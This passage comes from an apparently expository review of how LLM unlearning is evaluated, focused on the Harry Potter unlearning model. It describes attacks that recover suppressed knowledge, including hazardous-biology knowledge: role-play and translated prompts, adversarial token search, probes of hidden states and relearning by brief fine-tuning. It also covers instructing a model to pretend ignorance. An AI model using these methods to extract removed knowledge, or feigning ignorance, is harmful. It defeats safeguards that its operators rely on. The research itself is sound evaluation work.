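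Batorski and colleagues rank methods by a single figure. Half of it is the score on the wiki questions, and the other half is the average of 100 − VerbMem, 100 − KnowMem and 100 − |PrivLeak|. GROM gets 76.2 and the retrained model gets 80.1. A model with the retrained model's wiki score and zeros for VerbMem, KnowMem and PrivLeak would get 87.3, so the formula ranks it above the retrained model, which represents perfect unlearning. It would be better to rank methods by their distance from the retrained model, because a score below the retrained model's can mean that the method has damaged something it should have left alone.

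Batorski and colleagues also adapted their method to the test. On TOFU and MUSE, which grade the text a model writes, they lowered the probability of the forget set's own words. For a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, they instead scrambled the model's internal states because, they reasoned, making particular words less likely has little effect when the answer is only a letter. By that reasoning, GROM's good scores on Books are weak evidence of how the same model would do on a multiple-choice quiz about Harry Potter.

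## What changing the prompt brings back

The simplest way to look for suppressed knowledge is to ask for the same information differently, without changing the unlearned model. Researchers have tried this on the WHP model with translations, role play, trivia questions and prompts that a program finds by trial and error. How much knowledge they recovered depended heavily on the type of prompt. The model still added few Harry Potter details to stories, but it answered trivia questions about as well as the original model.

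### Adding text to story openings

Lynch and colleagues repeated the Familiarity test with extra text in the prompt. Without that text, the WHP model had scored 0.09 and the original model about 0.39.

Two of the additions were role-playing prompts, a type that had previously worked against Llama 2's safety training. One cast the model as an expert on the series, and the other gave a sentimental reason for needing its help. These prompts raised the WHP model's score modestly and brought it somewhat closer to the original model's. Adding the first few lines of the first novel, a one-paragraph summary of the series or a three-paragraph summary also raised the score, but the WHP model stayed below the original throughout.

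The rise after a summary is weaker evidence than it looks. The shorter summary names Ron Weasley, Hermione Granger, Hogwarts and Lord Voldemort, and the longer one adds Dumbledore and Muggles. Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the expected answers out of both. However, a continuation earns the top grade for any name from the books that isn't in the prompt, and it is unclear from the paper whether the grader was given the summary. If the grader wasn't, a model could earn the top grade by copying "Hermione" from the summary, even if it had never trained on the books. The role-playing prompts avoid this problem because they reveal little more than the title.

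### Trivia questions

Lynch and colleagues suspected that Familiarity favours name replacement, so they also had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions about the series. In one version, the model answered in a sentence and GPT-4 marked the answer. In the other, the model chose between options A and B, and the wrong option could be easy or hard to rule out.

| Question | Right answer | Easy wrong option | Hard wrong option |
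|---|---|---|---|
| Harry's owl | Hedwig | Garfield | Errol |
| First Potions teacher | Severus Snape | Professor Charles Xavier | Professor McGonagall |
| Harry's Quidditch position | Seeker | Goalkeeper | Chaser |

The WHP model did slightly better than the original on short answers. It did worse on two-choice questions, but the gap was far smaller than the 77% drop in Familiarity.

Choosing A or B requires no Harry Potter vocabulary, which explains the two-choice result. The training did not teach the model to avoid the letter A, and the same was true of the gradient ascent models that Ye and colleagues tested.

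Guessing also makes the gap look smaller than it is. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2,

which means that k = 2 × accuracy − 1. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% would look minor, yet the share of answers the model knew would have fallen from 60% to 40%. The easy options raise the floor further, since a model needs no knowledge of the novels to reject a cartoon cat as the name of Harry's owl.

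Short answers have no such floor, and vocabulary can't explain the result, because the model had to write "Hedwig" or "Severus Snape" itself. Lynch and colleagues point out that answering questions is a different task from the story-like writing that the training targeted. The WHP model does get some direct questions wrong, including who Harry Potter is. But the trivia prompts identify the topic as Harry Potter, and many contain other clues, such as "Potions" or "Quidditch", that could lead to the answer. Unlearning can't have taught the model any trivia, so the WHP model's small lead over the original is probably due to chance or to the grading.

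The short-answer questions are the best evidence from Lynch and colleagues' prompts that the training left knowledge in place, but they don't show that this knowledge came from the novels. The name of Harry's owl appears widely on the web, so a model retrained without the novels might well know it. Eldan and Russinovich defended the leaks they found in a similar way, but that defence fits poorly with their forget set, which included discussions and wiki-like entries about the books.

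### Conflicting results in Russian

Fine-tuning in one language does not always carry over to others, so a model that has unlearned a book in English might still discuss it in Russian. Two studies of the WHP model appear to conflict on whether this happens.

Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the story openings into Spanish and Russian. Familiarity dropped a lot for both the original model and the WHP model, and the WHP model still scored lower. They concluded that the forgetting had largely carried over, but they had little confidence in this because the original model did so badly in both languages that unlearning had little familiarity to reduce.

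Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, report that the unlearned model answers correctly when asked in Russian. In their three examples, they asked who Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Severus Snape are. The model identified each as a character from J.K. Rowling's novels and added that Snape teaches at a school of magic. They also attribute the same observation to Lynch and colleagues, who did not report it.

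The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Lynch and colleagues averaged over a large set of story openings and ran the original model for comparison. Schwarzschild and colleagues asked direct questions, two of which mention the Harry Potter books, and don't report how many other questions the model got wrong. In English, too, the WHP model does much better on direct questions than on story openings.

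A model retrained without the books could also give the Russian answers. But the WHP model's answer to the same question in English is that Harry Potter is a British actor, so the correct answer was evidently still in the weights and the training had suppressed it in English. Asking both models the 1,239 trivia questions in Russian would show how general this is.

### Finding what the training missed

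Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, looked for passages that the unlearning had barely affected. They used a score called Min-K% Prob, which works like the test behind PrivLeak. It averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text, here the bottom 20%.

The researchers cut the first four novels into about 1,000 chunks of 512 words and scored each chunk with both the WHP model and the original. In 188 chunks, the two scores were within about 15% of each other, which suggested that unlearning might have failed there. They gave the WHP model the first 200 words of each of these chunks and sampled 20 continuations. GPT-4 then rated from 1 to 5 how closely the continuations matched the real story.

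Ten chunks scored 4 or more. The paper reports that 5.3% of continuations reached this level, but 10 is 5.3% of 188, so the percentage probably refers to chunks. Two hundred words of a scene can also reveal much of what happens next. Shi and colleagues did not run the original model on the same openings, so the ratings don't show how much the WHP model had forgotten.

Their question-answering test is more revealing. They had GPT-4 write 1,000 questions about the series and selected 103 using the same comparison of scores. The WHP model answered each question 20 times. On average, its answers to the selected questions contained 23% of the words in the reference answer, compared with 10% for the other questions. These percentages measure word overlap, not accuracy. If the reference answer is "Hedwig is a white owl", the wrong answer "Hedwig is a black cat" scores 60%.

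Some of the correct answers came with invented sources. The model answered that a dragon guards the vaults at Gringotts, but placed the bank in "the Harry Roper series by T.L. Knighton". It answered that "Alohomora" unlocks doors, but attributed the spell to a series called "Magic for Good". It also gave the name of Hagrid's giant spider, Aragog, without inventing another series.

It is easy to guess that a dragon guards treasure, but hard to guess the meaning of "Alohomora" or the spider's name. In the first two answers, the training had broken the link between the fact and Harry Potter, but other words in the question still led to the fact. This would be expected if name replacement had changed which prompts retrieve a fact without removing the fact.

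A model with a 5% chance of giving the right answer on each attempt would give it at least once in 20 attempts 64% of the time. The examples therefore show that the WHP model can produce these facts, but not that it usually does. Even a model retrained without the novels could have learned the facts from fan sites.

### Prompts found by a search program

A program can try far more wordings than a person can. The usual method adds a string of random tokens to the prompt and calculates which token replacements would make a chosen output more likely. It tests many of these, keeps the best one and repeats. The resulting strings are often meaningless to a reader. The method needs access to the model's weights, so it tests what someone with a downloaded copy could extract.

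To and Le (2025) built a system called LURK on this method in *Harry Potter is Still Here!* It searches for a string that makes the model begin its reply with a phrase about magic, without specifying any fact that should follow. In one example, the phrase itself names Harry Potter. Another language model checks each reply, and the search stops when one contains a correct reference to the books that wasn't in the question.

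They applied name replacement to four models and tested them on 250 of Eldan and Russinovich's story openings, plus the question of who Harry Potter is. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced a reference to the books.

| Model | Original, ordinary prompts | Unlearned, ordinary prompts | Unlearned, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.7 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
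| Llama-2-13B | 69.7 | 15.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6 | 22.7 | 67.3 |

To and Le conclude that unlearning suppressed the larger models' knowledge instead of removing it. The rise for Llama-2-13B is hard to explain otherwise, but the last column isn't comparable with the first. The search gives each prompt many chances to succeed and pushes the model towards the subject of magic. That is probably why the unlearned Llama-3.1-8B scored higher with the search than the original did on ordinary prompts. To and Le did not run the search on the original models or on ICLM-7B, their example elsewhere of a model that never trained on the books.

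The result for OPT-2.7B roughly indicates what the missing comparison would show. Ordinary prompts revealed no knowledge of the books in the original model, yet the search obtained references from 5.2% of prompts after unlearning. The original may have contained knowledge that ordinary prompts didn't reveal, or the search may produce a few references from almost any model. If the search does produce them from almost any model, the 8.4% for Llama-2-7B, a model the same size as the one Eldan and Russinovich used, is not far above what the search alone would produce.

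To and Le also tested Eldan and Russinovich's grading prompt on 50 questions and answers about Harry Potter, using the small model GPT-4o mini. Only 28% of the leaks it reported were real, even when they counted just the top grade. This result makes it more plausible that lenient grading explains part of Lynch and colleagues' higher Familiarity scores, although they used a different version of GPT-4.

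Schwarzschild and colleagues used the same search method to measure memorization. They count a text as memorized if the search finds a prompt that has fewer tokens than the text and makes the model write the text exactly. The length limit rules out prompts that contain the text and ask the model to repeat it. As a check, they tried random strings and news reports published after the models' training, and found no such prompt for any of them.

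The paper reports that the search could draw out 57% of the Harry Potter texts from the original Llama-2-7B chat model and 50% after unlearning. This is the strongest result against removal among the prompt-based tests, but the paper describes it in two ways. It first says that the prompts were optimized without any information about the true answer. It then uses the same chart to show how many texts can be produced by a prompt shorter than the text itself, and finding such a prompt requires already knowing the text. Under the second description, the result concerns what the weights contain, not what a user could learn from the model.

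The checks on random strings and news used a different family of models, Pythia, and none of the tests included a model trained without the novels. The paper's example of a recovered text is Dumbledore's remark that our choices reveal more about us than our abilities. This quotation is so popular that a model trained without the novels could have memorized it from other sources, as Phi 4 had done with famous lines in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates.

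In another test, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers to Harry Potter questions. Unlearning made the right answers less likely, but they remained clearly more likely than the wrong ones. A model can therefore stop writing an answer while still assigning it a higher probability than the alternatives, which is consistent with the good results on two-choice trivia.

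### Telling a model to feign ignorance

If an instruction in the prompt can produce the same scores as unlearning, those scores can't show that unlearning removed anything from the weights. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* by telling five models to answer as if they had never known the Harry Potter books and not to reveal that they were pretending.

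The instruction halved the Familiarity score of Llama-2-7B chat, a smaller drop than 20 updates of name replacement had produced. Larger models followed it better. Given the instruction, Llama-2-13B scored lower than the 7B model did after 20 updates, and GPT-4 scored lower than any of the Llama 2 models, including the fully fine-tuned one.

Lynch and colleagues also found that fine-tuning was more effective than instructions on the 7B model. The two instructions they tried lowered the original model's Familiarity, but not to the WHP model's level, and barely changed the WHP model's score.

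Name replacement therefore has more effect than asking the model to pretend it doesn't know the books, at least for a model of this size. But GPT-4's result shows that a model can get a low Familiarity score without losing any knowledge. GPT-4 got the best score in the comparison, even though it knew the novels well enough to compile Eldan and Russinovich's dictionary of names and the instruction to pretend didn't change its weights.

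The instruction also affected performance on questions unrelated to Harry Potter. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-2-7B chat gained or lost on four benchmarks, compared with the original model without the instruction.

| Benchmark | With the instruction | After 120 updates of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | −38.8 | −2.0 |
| ARC-Easy | −10.5 | −2.0 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.2 | −1.0 |
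| ARC-Challenge | +1.5 | −2.6 |

HellaSwag asks for the most sensible of four endings to a passage, so guessing would score 25%. The instructed model scored only 18.9%.

An instruction is also easier to get around. Schwarzschild and colleagues told Llama-2-7B chat not to give famous quotations, and it refused to give them until they added a few tokens found by their search. All five quotations they tested still counted as memorized with the instruction in place.

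On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the instruction that Thaker and colleagues used had no effect. A filter that blocked any answer containing a forgotten author's name stopped 92% to 100% of the answers it should have. The filter suppresses knowledge by design, since the model still produces the answer, which the filter then hides.

Thaker and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough when people can use a model only through a company's service. They also argue that removing data from a later version may be pointless if the original weights are already public. That applies to Llama-2-7B, which anyone can still download with its knowledge of Harry Potter intact. Their case for suppression is reasonable for privacy, though they tested only ordinary questions, not attempts to trick the model. Suppression also doesn't help a publisher who objects to the text being in the weights.

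### New formats and longer conversations

By 2026, researchers had extended these tests to newer models and methods, but seldom to books. In *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, Garber and Tirer (2026) give an example from TOFU of how much the direction of a question can matter. They used an earlier method to make a model forget an invented author, Ji-Yeon Park. The model gave a wrong name when asked which author was born in Seoul on a certain date, but it correctly answered Seoul when asked where Ji-Yeon Park was born.

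*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that passes most tests of this kind. The method trains the model to give a chosen safe reply, makes the original answer less likely, and restricts the weight changes to directions that have little effect on the retain set. After the model had unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors, the researchers asked it about them in other formats. In a fill-in-the-blank test, it gave the right answers an average probability of about 0.00001. On an odd-one-out test, it showed less knowledge of the forgotten authors than models trained with any of the five other methods.

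They also tested the method on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Accuracy was 24.4% to 24.7% in Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and at most 26.6% with role-playing and similar prompts. Guessing would score 25%. Unlearning lowered the score on a broad test of general knowledge only slightly, from 57.7% to 56.5%.

This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. Ju and colleagues tested only the unlearned model in translation, so it's unclear how well the original would have done in those languages. On TOFU, a statistical comparison with a retrained model gave a p-value of about 0.000001, so the unlearned model was easy to tell apart from one that had never trained on those authors. Perhaps it had learned to recognize questions about them and give the safe reply. TOFU's facts about each author are also short and separate, unlike the plot of a novel.

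Other methods did much worse in longer conversations. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, used the same hazardous-biology questions, which involve neither books nor invented facts. They let the model answer, then asked it to think again. In one version, they told it that its answer was wrong and removed that option. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

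| Model | First answer | After a request to reconsider | Wrong first answers corrected once that option was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |

The floor is higher in the last column because the second prompt rules out a wrong answer. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO still score far above that floor, so most of the knowledge must have survived. These models may have learned to favour one letter, as Gu and colleagues found in similar models. Removing that letter would then reveal the knowledge.

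RMU, which scrambles a model's hidden states for the forget set, withstood prompt changes much better. Pan and Wang suspect that it made the model less likely to change its answers rather than removing its knowledge. When they told the model that an answer was wrong but left that option available, it changed its answer only 18% of the time, while the original model almost always did. This can't explain the last column, though, where the model had to choose a different answer and did only slightly better than chance. The scrambling could still produce that result by preventing the model from using knowledge that remains in its weights.

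Pan and Wang also placed an unrelated conversation before the question. Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered some accuracy even when the conversation was about sociology and contained no multiple-choice questions. That conversation couldn't have supplied the answers, so this recovery is better evidence of suppression than the rise in Familiarity after a plot summary.

### Questions that take several steps

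Indirect questions can also elicit an unlearned fact. A model that no longer says that Hedwig is an owl may still be able to say what Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such questions from the Harry Potter novels and Wikidata, an online database of facts. The questions use six patterns of reasoning, including chaining facts, finding shared properties and eliminating alternatives.

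They tested six unlearning methods, though not name replacement, and measured how much of the original model's accuracy each one removed. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO removed 72% of it for direct questions and 61% for chains of facts, but only 31% for elimination and 27% for arguing backwards from something that didn't happen. The main table doesn't name its dataset. It probably covers the novels, because the paper elsewhere reports 93% for another method on the Wikidata facts with this model, well above any of that method's scores in the table.

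Some of these questions contain all the information needed to answer them. One example from the novels states that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person doesn't, then asks what follows. Anyone can work out that this person isn't a student of Dumbledore, even without having heard of him. Qian and colleagues checked that each question breaks down into the intended steps and has a single answer, but not whether a model could answer it without knowing the books. The example belongs to the backwards-reasoning pattern, on which NPO removed the least. Testing a model retrained without the novels would have revealed this problem.

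The same study tested two attacks that try to recover forgotten answers, one by repeating key words from the question and the other by sampling five answers and accepting any that was correct. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks recovered at most 6% of the answers forgotten with PALU, a method that evens out the probabilities of the most likely tokens at the start of a sensitive answer. But on the Wikidata facts, PALU halved that model's score on a general reasoning test, and on the larger Qwen3-14B the two attacks recovered between 41% and 61% of the answers.

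## What internal states and further training reveal

Most prompt-based tests require the model to write something. Anyone with the weights can also read the hidden states while the model processes a question, or train the model a little further to see whether the missing knowledge comes back. Lynch and colleagues tried both on the WHP model.

### Reading answers from hidden states

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. Suppose a model reads a question with two options, A and B. At the last token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers h₁, h₂ and so on. The probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

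score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

A positive score means A and a negative one means B. Researchers set w₁, w₂ and b by training the probe on questions with known answers, without changing the language model, and then test it on new questions. A weighted sum can't compute much by itself, so high accuracy suggests that the hidden states already separate right answers from wrong ones. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to outputs, uses linear probes to measure what a model retains without relying on what it writes.

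Lynch and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of the WHP model and the original, using their two-choice trivia questions. The probes did equally well on both models when the wrong option was easy to rule out, but slightly worse on the WHP model when it was hard. In every case, the probes chose the right answer more often than the original model did when it answered the questions directly.

Lynch and colleagues also tried unsupervised probes, which are trained without the right answers. Training finds a weighted sum that gives opposite verdicts on two contradictory answers to the same question. This doesn't establish which verdict means "true", so the researchers used the known answers afterwards to determine that. On easy questions the two models again gave similar results, but the WHP model's varied more from layer to layer, and probes on some layers did much worse than the model's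 own answers. The researchers suspect that those probes had picked up another feature that differs between the two answers. On hard questions, the unsupervised probes were inconsistent for both models and barely matched the models' own answers.

### What a probe learns for itself

A supervised probe trains on labelled examples, so it may learn to do the task itself instead of finding an answer the model has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. Because the labels were random, a probe could only succeed by memorizing which word had which label. They called the difference between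 the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good at the real task, but the neural network did almost as well on the meaningless one. The linear probe was more selective, which supports Lynch and colleagues' choice of a linear probe, yet it still learned a good part of the random labels. In a trivia test, a probe might likewise learn that "Severus Snape" is usually right if he is the answer to several questions.

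*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends selectivity as a check. A simpler version is to shuffle the labels, as *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did with a three-way classification task. Its probes were right 69% to 91% of the time with real labels, depending on the model, but averaged 33.2% with shuffled ones, almost exactly what guessing would give.

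Lynch and colleagues report no such check, but passing one wouldn't show that a probe had found knowledge from the novels. A probe could rule out Garfield as the name of Harry's owl using general knowledge alone, and shuffling the labels would destroy the resulting accuracy too.

Settling this would require running the same probe on a model retrained without the novels. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how language models develop during pretraining, uses a control that needs less compute and would also help. The control is a classifier trained only on which tokens appear in the prompt. If such a classifier could pick the right trivia answers, the probe could succeed even if the hidden states contained no knowledge of the plot.

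Comparing the WHP model with the original is still informative because the probes were tested on the same questions in both. Name replacement cut Familiarity sharply but only slightly changed what the probes could read. The hard questions are the better evidence, since telling Hedwig from Errol, another owl in the series, takes some knowledge of Harry Potter. Most of the information about those questions that the probes could read in the original model's hidden states remained after unlearning, but it is unclear how much came from the novels rather than the web.

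### Retraining on the novels

In the relearning test, researchers train the model briefly on related text. They assume that undoing suppression takes less training than learning the same material for the first time.

Lynch and colleagues trained the WHP model and the original on five-sentence excerpts from the first three Harry Potter novels, using 800 sentences (about 1% of the series) in one experiment and 8,000 (about 10%) in another. To imitate someone with little computing power, they used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged. They then repeated the Familiarity test, which covers all seven books.

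After training on 8,000 sentences, the WHP model scored close to the original model's score before any extra training. It still scored lower than an original model trained on the same sentences.

The recovery is weak evidence of suppression, because Familiarity scores rise when a model's stories use names from the books, and 8,000 sentences from three of the novels would include nearly all the main characters. A model that had never encountered Harry Potter could learn those names from the excerpts. Lynch and colleagues did not train such a model, so nobody knows how much of the recovered score came from knowledge that survived unlearning. The remaining gap could also have either of two causes. Name replacement may have removed some knowledge for good, or the extra training may have been too short to undo all of the suppression.

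### Recovering a name that the training text leaves out

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, criticize Lynch and colleagues' choice of excerpts for this reason and use training text that doesn't contain the answers. In one experiment, they repeated the Harry Potter task with name replacement, but didn't use the released WHP model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the novels, questions and answers, and fan discussions, then made it unlearn them using labels produced by Eldan and Russinovich's method.

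The relearning experiment used a copy of one of the novels with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" deleted. The test had ten questions whose answer is Hermione Granger, such as which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The unlearned model answered "Emily". After 400 steps of training on the censored novel, it answered "Hermione Granger".

Relearning recovered the name more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been brief, but longer unlearning made recovery harder. More relearning didn't always help. After 1,600 relearning steps, the model attributed the house-elf campaign to Dolores Umbridge, perhaps because the censored text had trained it to avoid naming Hermione.

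In a second version, Hu and colleagues deleted only the words "Hermione" and "Ron" and left the surnames in place. Before relearning, the unlearned model said that Harry's friends were Sarah and Tomas. Afterward, it named Hermione Granger and Ron Weasley.

The censored text could not have taught the model the missing names, so they must still have been in its weights. This is the most direct evidence so far that name replacement suppresses knowledge. But the ten questions share a single answer, and a model that had merely become more likely to say "Hermione Granger" would get all of them right. A model retrained without the novels would also have learned from the web who Hermione is. The experiment therefore shows that unlearning had hidden something Eldan and Russinovich wanted to erase, but not that anything found only in the novels had survived.

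### Recovering a passage word for word

Hu and colleagues' other Harry Potter experiment concerns the wording of the novels. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B chat on eight paragraphs from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it had memorized them, then applied five unlearning methods, none of which was name replacement. For relearning, they used an essay of about a thousand words that GPT-4 wrote about Harry, Ron and Hermione. It described their birthdays, wands and personalities but contained no text from the eight paragraphs.

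The researchers gave each model the first halves of 15 short extracts and measured how closely its continuations matched the second halves. They scored the match with the word-overlap measure that Lee and colleagues used, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.84.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 |
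| Gradient ascent, with training on other text | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent, other predictions held steady | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 |

SCRUB alternates between pushing the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original's and keeping its other predictions close to them.

One extract stops just before Hermione's name, in a sentence about letters from Harry's best friends. The model unlearned with gradient ascent kept repeating "Hed", the start of "Hedwig". After relearning, it finished the sentence exactly as Rowling wrote it. On another extract, it failed and produced garbled fragments from elsewhere in the memorized paragraphs.

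As a control, which Lynch and colleagues' experiment lacks, Hu and colleagues also trained an ordinary Llama-2-7B on the same essay. This model had not been through the memorization step, and it scored 0.145 before training and 0.141 after. Training on the essay therefore did not teach it the wording, so the much higher scores in the last column must come from text still in the unlearned models' weights. For this passage, the five unlearning methods had only suppressed the wording.

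#### Why related text helps

Hu and colleagues attribute relearning to associations between tokens in the training text. Unlearning makes each token less probable but may leave these associations in place, so training on one token can bring back another associated with it.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on lists of common English first names in which "Anthony Mark" sometimes appeared as a pair. They made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The table shows how often the pair came back.

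| Retraining steps | Pair appeared once in the original data | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Harry, Ron and Hermione appear together throughout seven novels and many web pages, so their names should be among the easiest things to recover through relearning. A detail that appears only once might not return even if the weights still contain it, so failure to recover it is weak evidence that it was removed.

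### Relearning from unrelated text

If associations explain relearning, training on text about Harry Potter should restore more of what was unlearned than training on text about something else. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, tested this with texts of varying relevance. For Harry Potter trivia, it used descriptions of the series, general writing about wizards and magic, and "Lorem ipsum" filler. The more relevant texts appeared to restore more.

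In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that this comparison was flawed because the texts differed in length, so one pass through a longer text gave the model more updates. They gave every text the same number of updates and recorded the best score each reached during training. On the Harry Potter task, training on the filler then recovered about as much as training on the descriptions of Harry Potter.

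Filler can't teach a model anything about Hogwarts, so the higher score after training on it suggests the knowledge was only suppressed, but the models may instead have started writing ordinary sentences again. They had been unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, which can ruin a model's ability to write. The score measured word overlap with the original model's answers, and ordinary sentences share some words with almost any answer.

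*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives a clear example of relearning repairing a model, Zephyr-7B, that gradient ascent had wrecked. Relearning raised the model's accuracy on the forgotten questions by about 17 percentage points, but it also raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55%. A relearning test therefore needs to measure general ability as well, to show whether the training restored particular knowledge or just made the model work again.

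Irrelevant text gave no such benefit in tests that used multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, where general fluency matters less. In Hu and colleagues' test, a model unlearned with gradient ascent answered 24.7% of questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. Training on gibberish left the score at 25.1%, while related text raised it to 47.8% in English and 43.8% in German. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) likewise found that a small number of relevant examples fully restored the forgotten knowledge, while irrelevant ones did not. Filler text probably succeeded on Harry Potter partly because of how Yoon and colleagues scored it.

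Their explanation is that the form of the sentences matters more than the topic. They tested it on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, by trying to recover ten authors' full names. One relearning set contained questions about where those authors were born and what they did, while the other contained questions about different authors' full names. Training on the second set always recovered more names. In one case with gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered none, even though its questions contained the names the model was supposed to recall.

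Unlearning seems to have blocked a way of answering, and training the model on the same kind of answer about other people removed the block. The test counted only exact full names, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. These would be very hard to guess from a birthplace and birth date, so they must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

### Facts that cannot be guessed from one another

Deeb and Roger designed a test that distinguishes recovering a model's knowledge from teaching it again. They retrain the model on some of the unlearned facts, then ask it about other, unrelated unlearned facts. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for instance, doesn't help a model work out when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain.

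They used four groups of facts: the years of major events in the 20th century, academic subjects, hazardous knowledge, and randomly generated birth years for invented people. Llama 3 8B had learned the first three in pretraining. The researchers taught it the birth years by fine-tuning. In each group, they retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on another 157. They measured the result with

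recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model,

where both accuracies are for the held-out facts, after the same retraining.

They tested three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. For the invented birth years, the rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two.

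Guessing inflates these recovery rates, because each question has four options and a model that guessed every answer would score about 25%. If the original model scores 90% and an unlearned model scores 80%, the recovery rate is 89%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the rate to 55/65, or 85%, which is still most of the knowledge. But a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 25/90, or 28%, so a rate below 35% may mean that almost nothing came back, as we would expect if unlearning had removed the knowledge.

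Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, in a way that is easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that first fine-tune a model on the material, including TOFU and the Harry Potter part of Lee and colleagues' benchmark, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on a model that learned the material in pretraining. The WHP model learned about Harry Potter in pretraining, and pretrained knowledge survived unlearning best in Deeb and Roger's tests. They did not test name replacement. The closest method they tested was training on wrong answers, which also gives the model something else to say. It too left most of the pretrained facts recoverable.

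#### Checking the test itself

To check that the birth years were independent, Deeb and Roger ran the same retraining on a model that had never learned any of them. Its best accuracy on the held-out people was 31.2%, not far above guessing. An earlier version of their list accidentally included some names twice, with different birth years. Retraining with that list recovered the unlearned information, but once they replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of the information for two of the three methods.

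The researchers also checked that the test could detect hidden knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Unlearning left the first half unchanged, so the facts had to be intact there. Accuracy on the forgotten people dropped to 35%, while accuracy on people the model had not been made to forget remained at 82%. Retraining on some of the forgotten people quickly brought accuracy on the other forgotten people back to 83%.

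The test could still miss some kinds of suppression. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a separate part of the model. Retraining on some facts would then not recover the others, even though the model still contained them.

### Why the control matters

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that a relearning test can easily teach a model what the test is supposed to recover. They took Phi-1.5, released before the TOFU benchmark existed, and trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors improved significantly, though it had never learned anything about them. Presumably the training questions revealed patterns in how the authors and the wrong options were made up. The same improvement in an unlearned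 model would have looked like recovered knowledge.

The result also depends on the answer format. Feng and colleagues retrained models that had unlearned hazardous biology. Retraining brought accuracy back to about the original level when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. Deeb and Roger's figures also come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how well the retrained models could write out the answers. Still, if the retraining didn't supply the answers, a model that picks the right letter far more often than chance must have retained some information about them.

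The amount of retraining can help rule out the possibility that the model learned the answers anew. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier result in which retraining a model unlearned with RMU on five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy on hazardous biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to so many questions, so the knowledge was almost certainly suppressed rather than removed.

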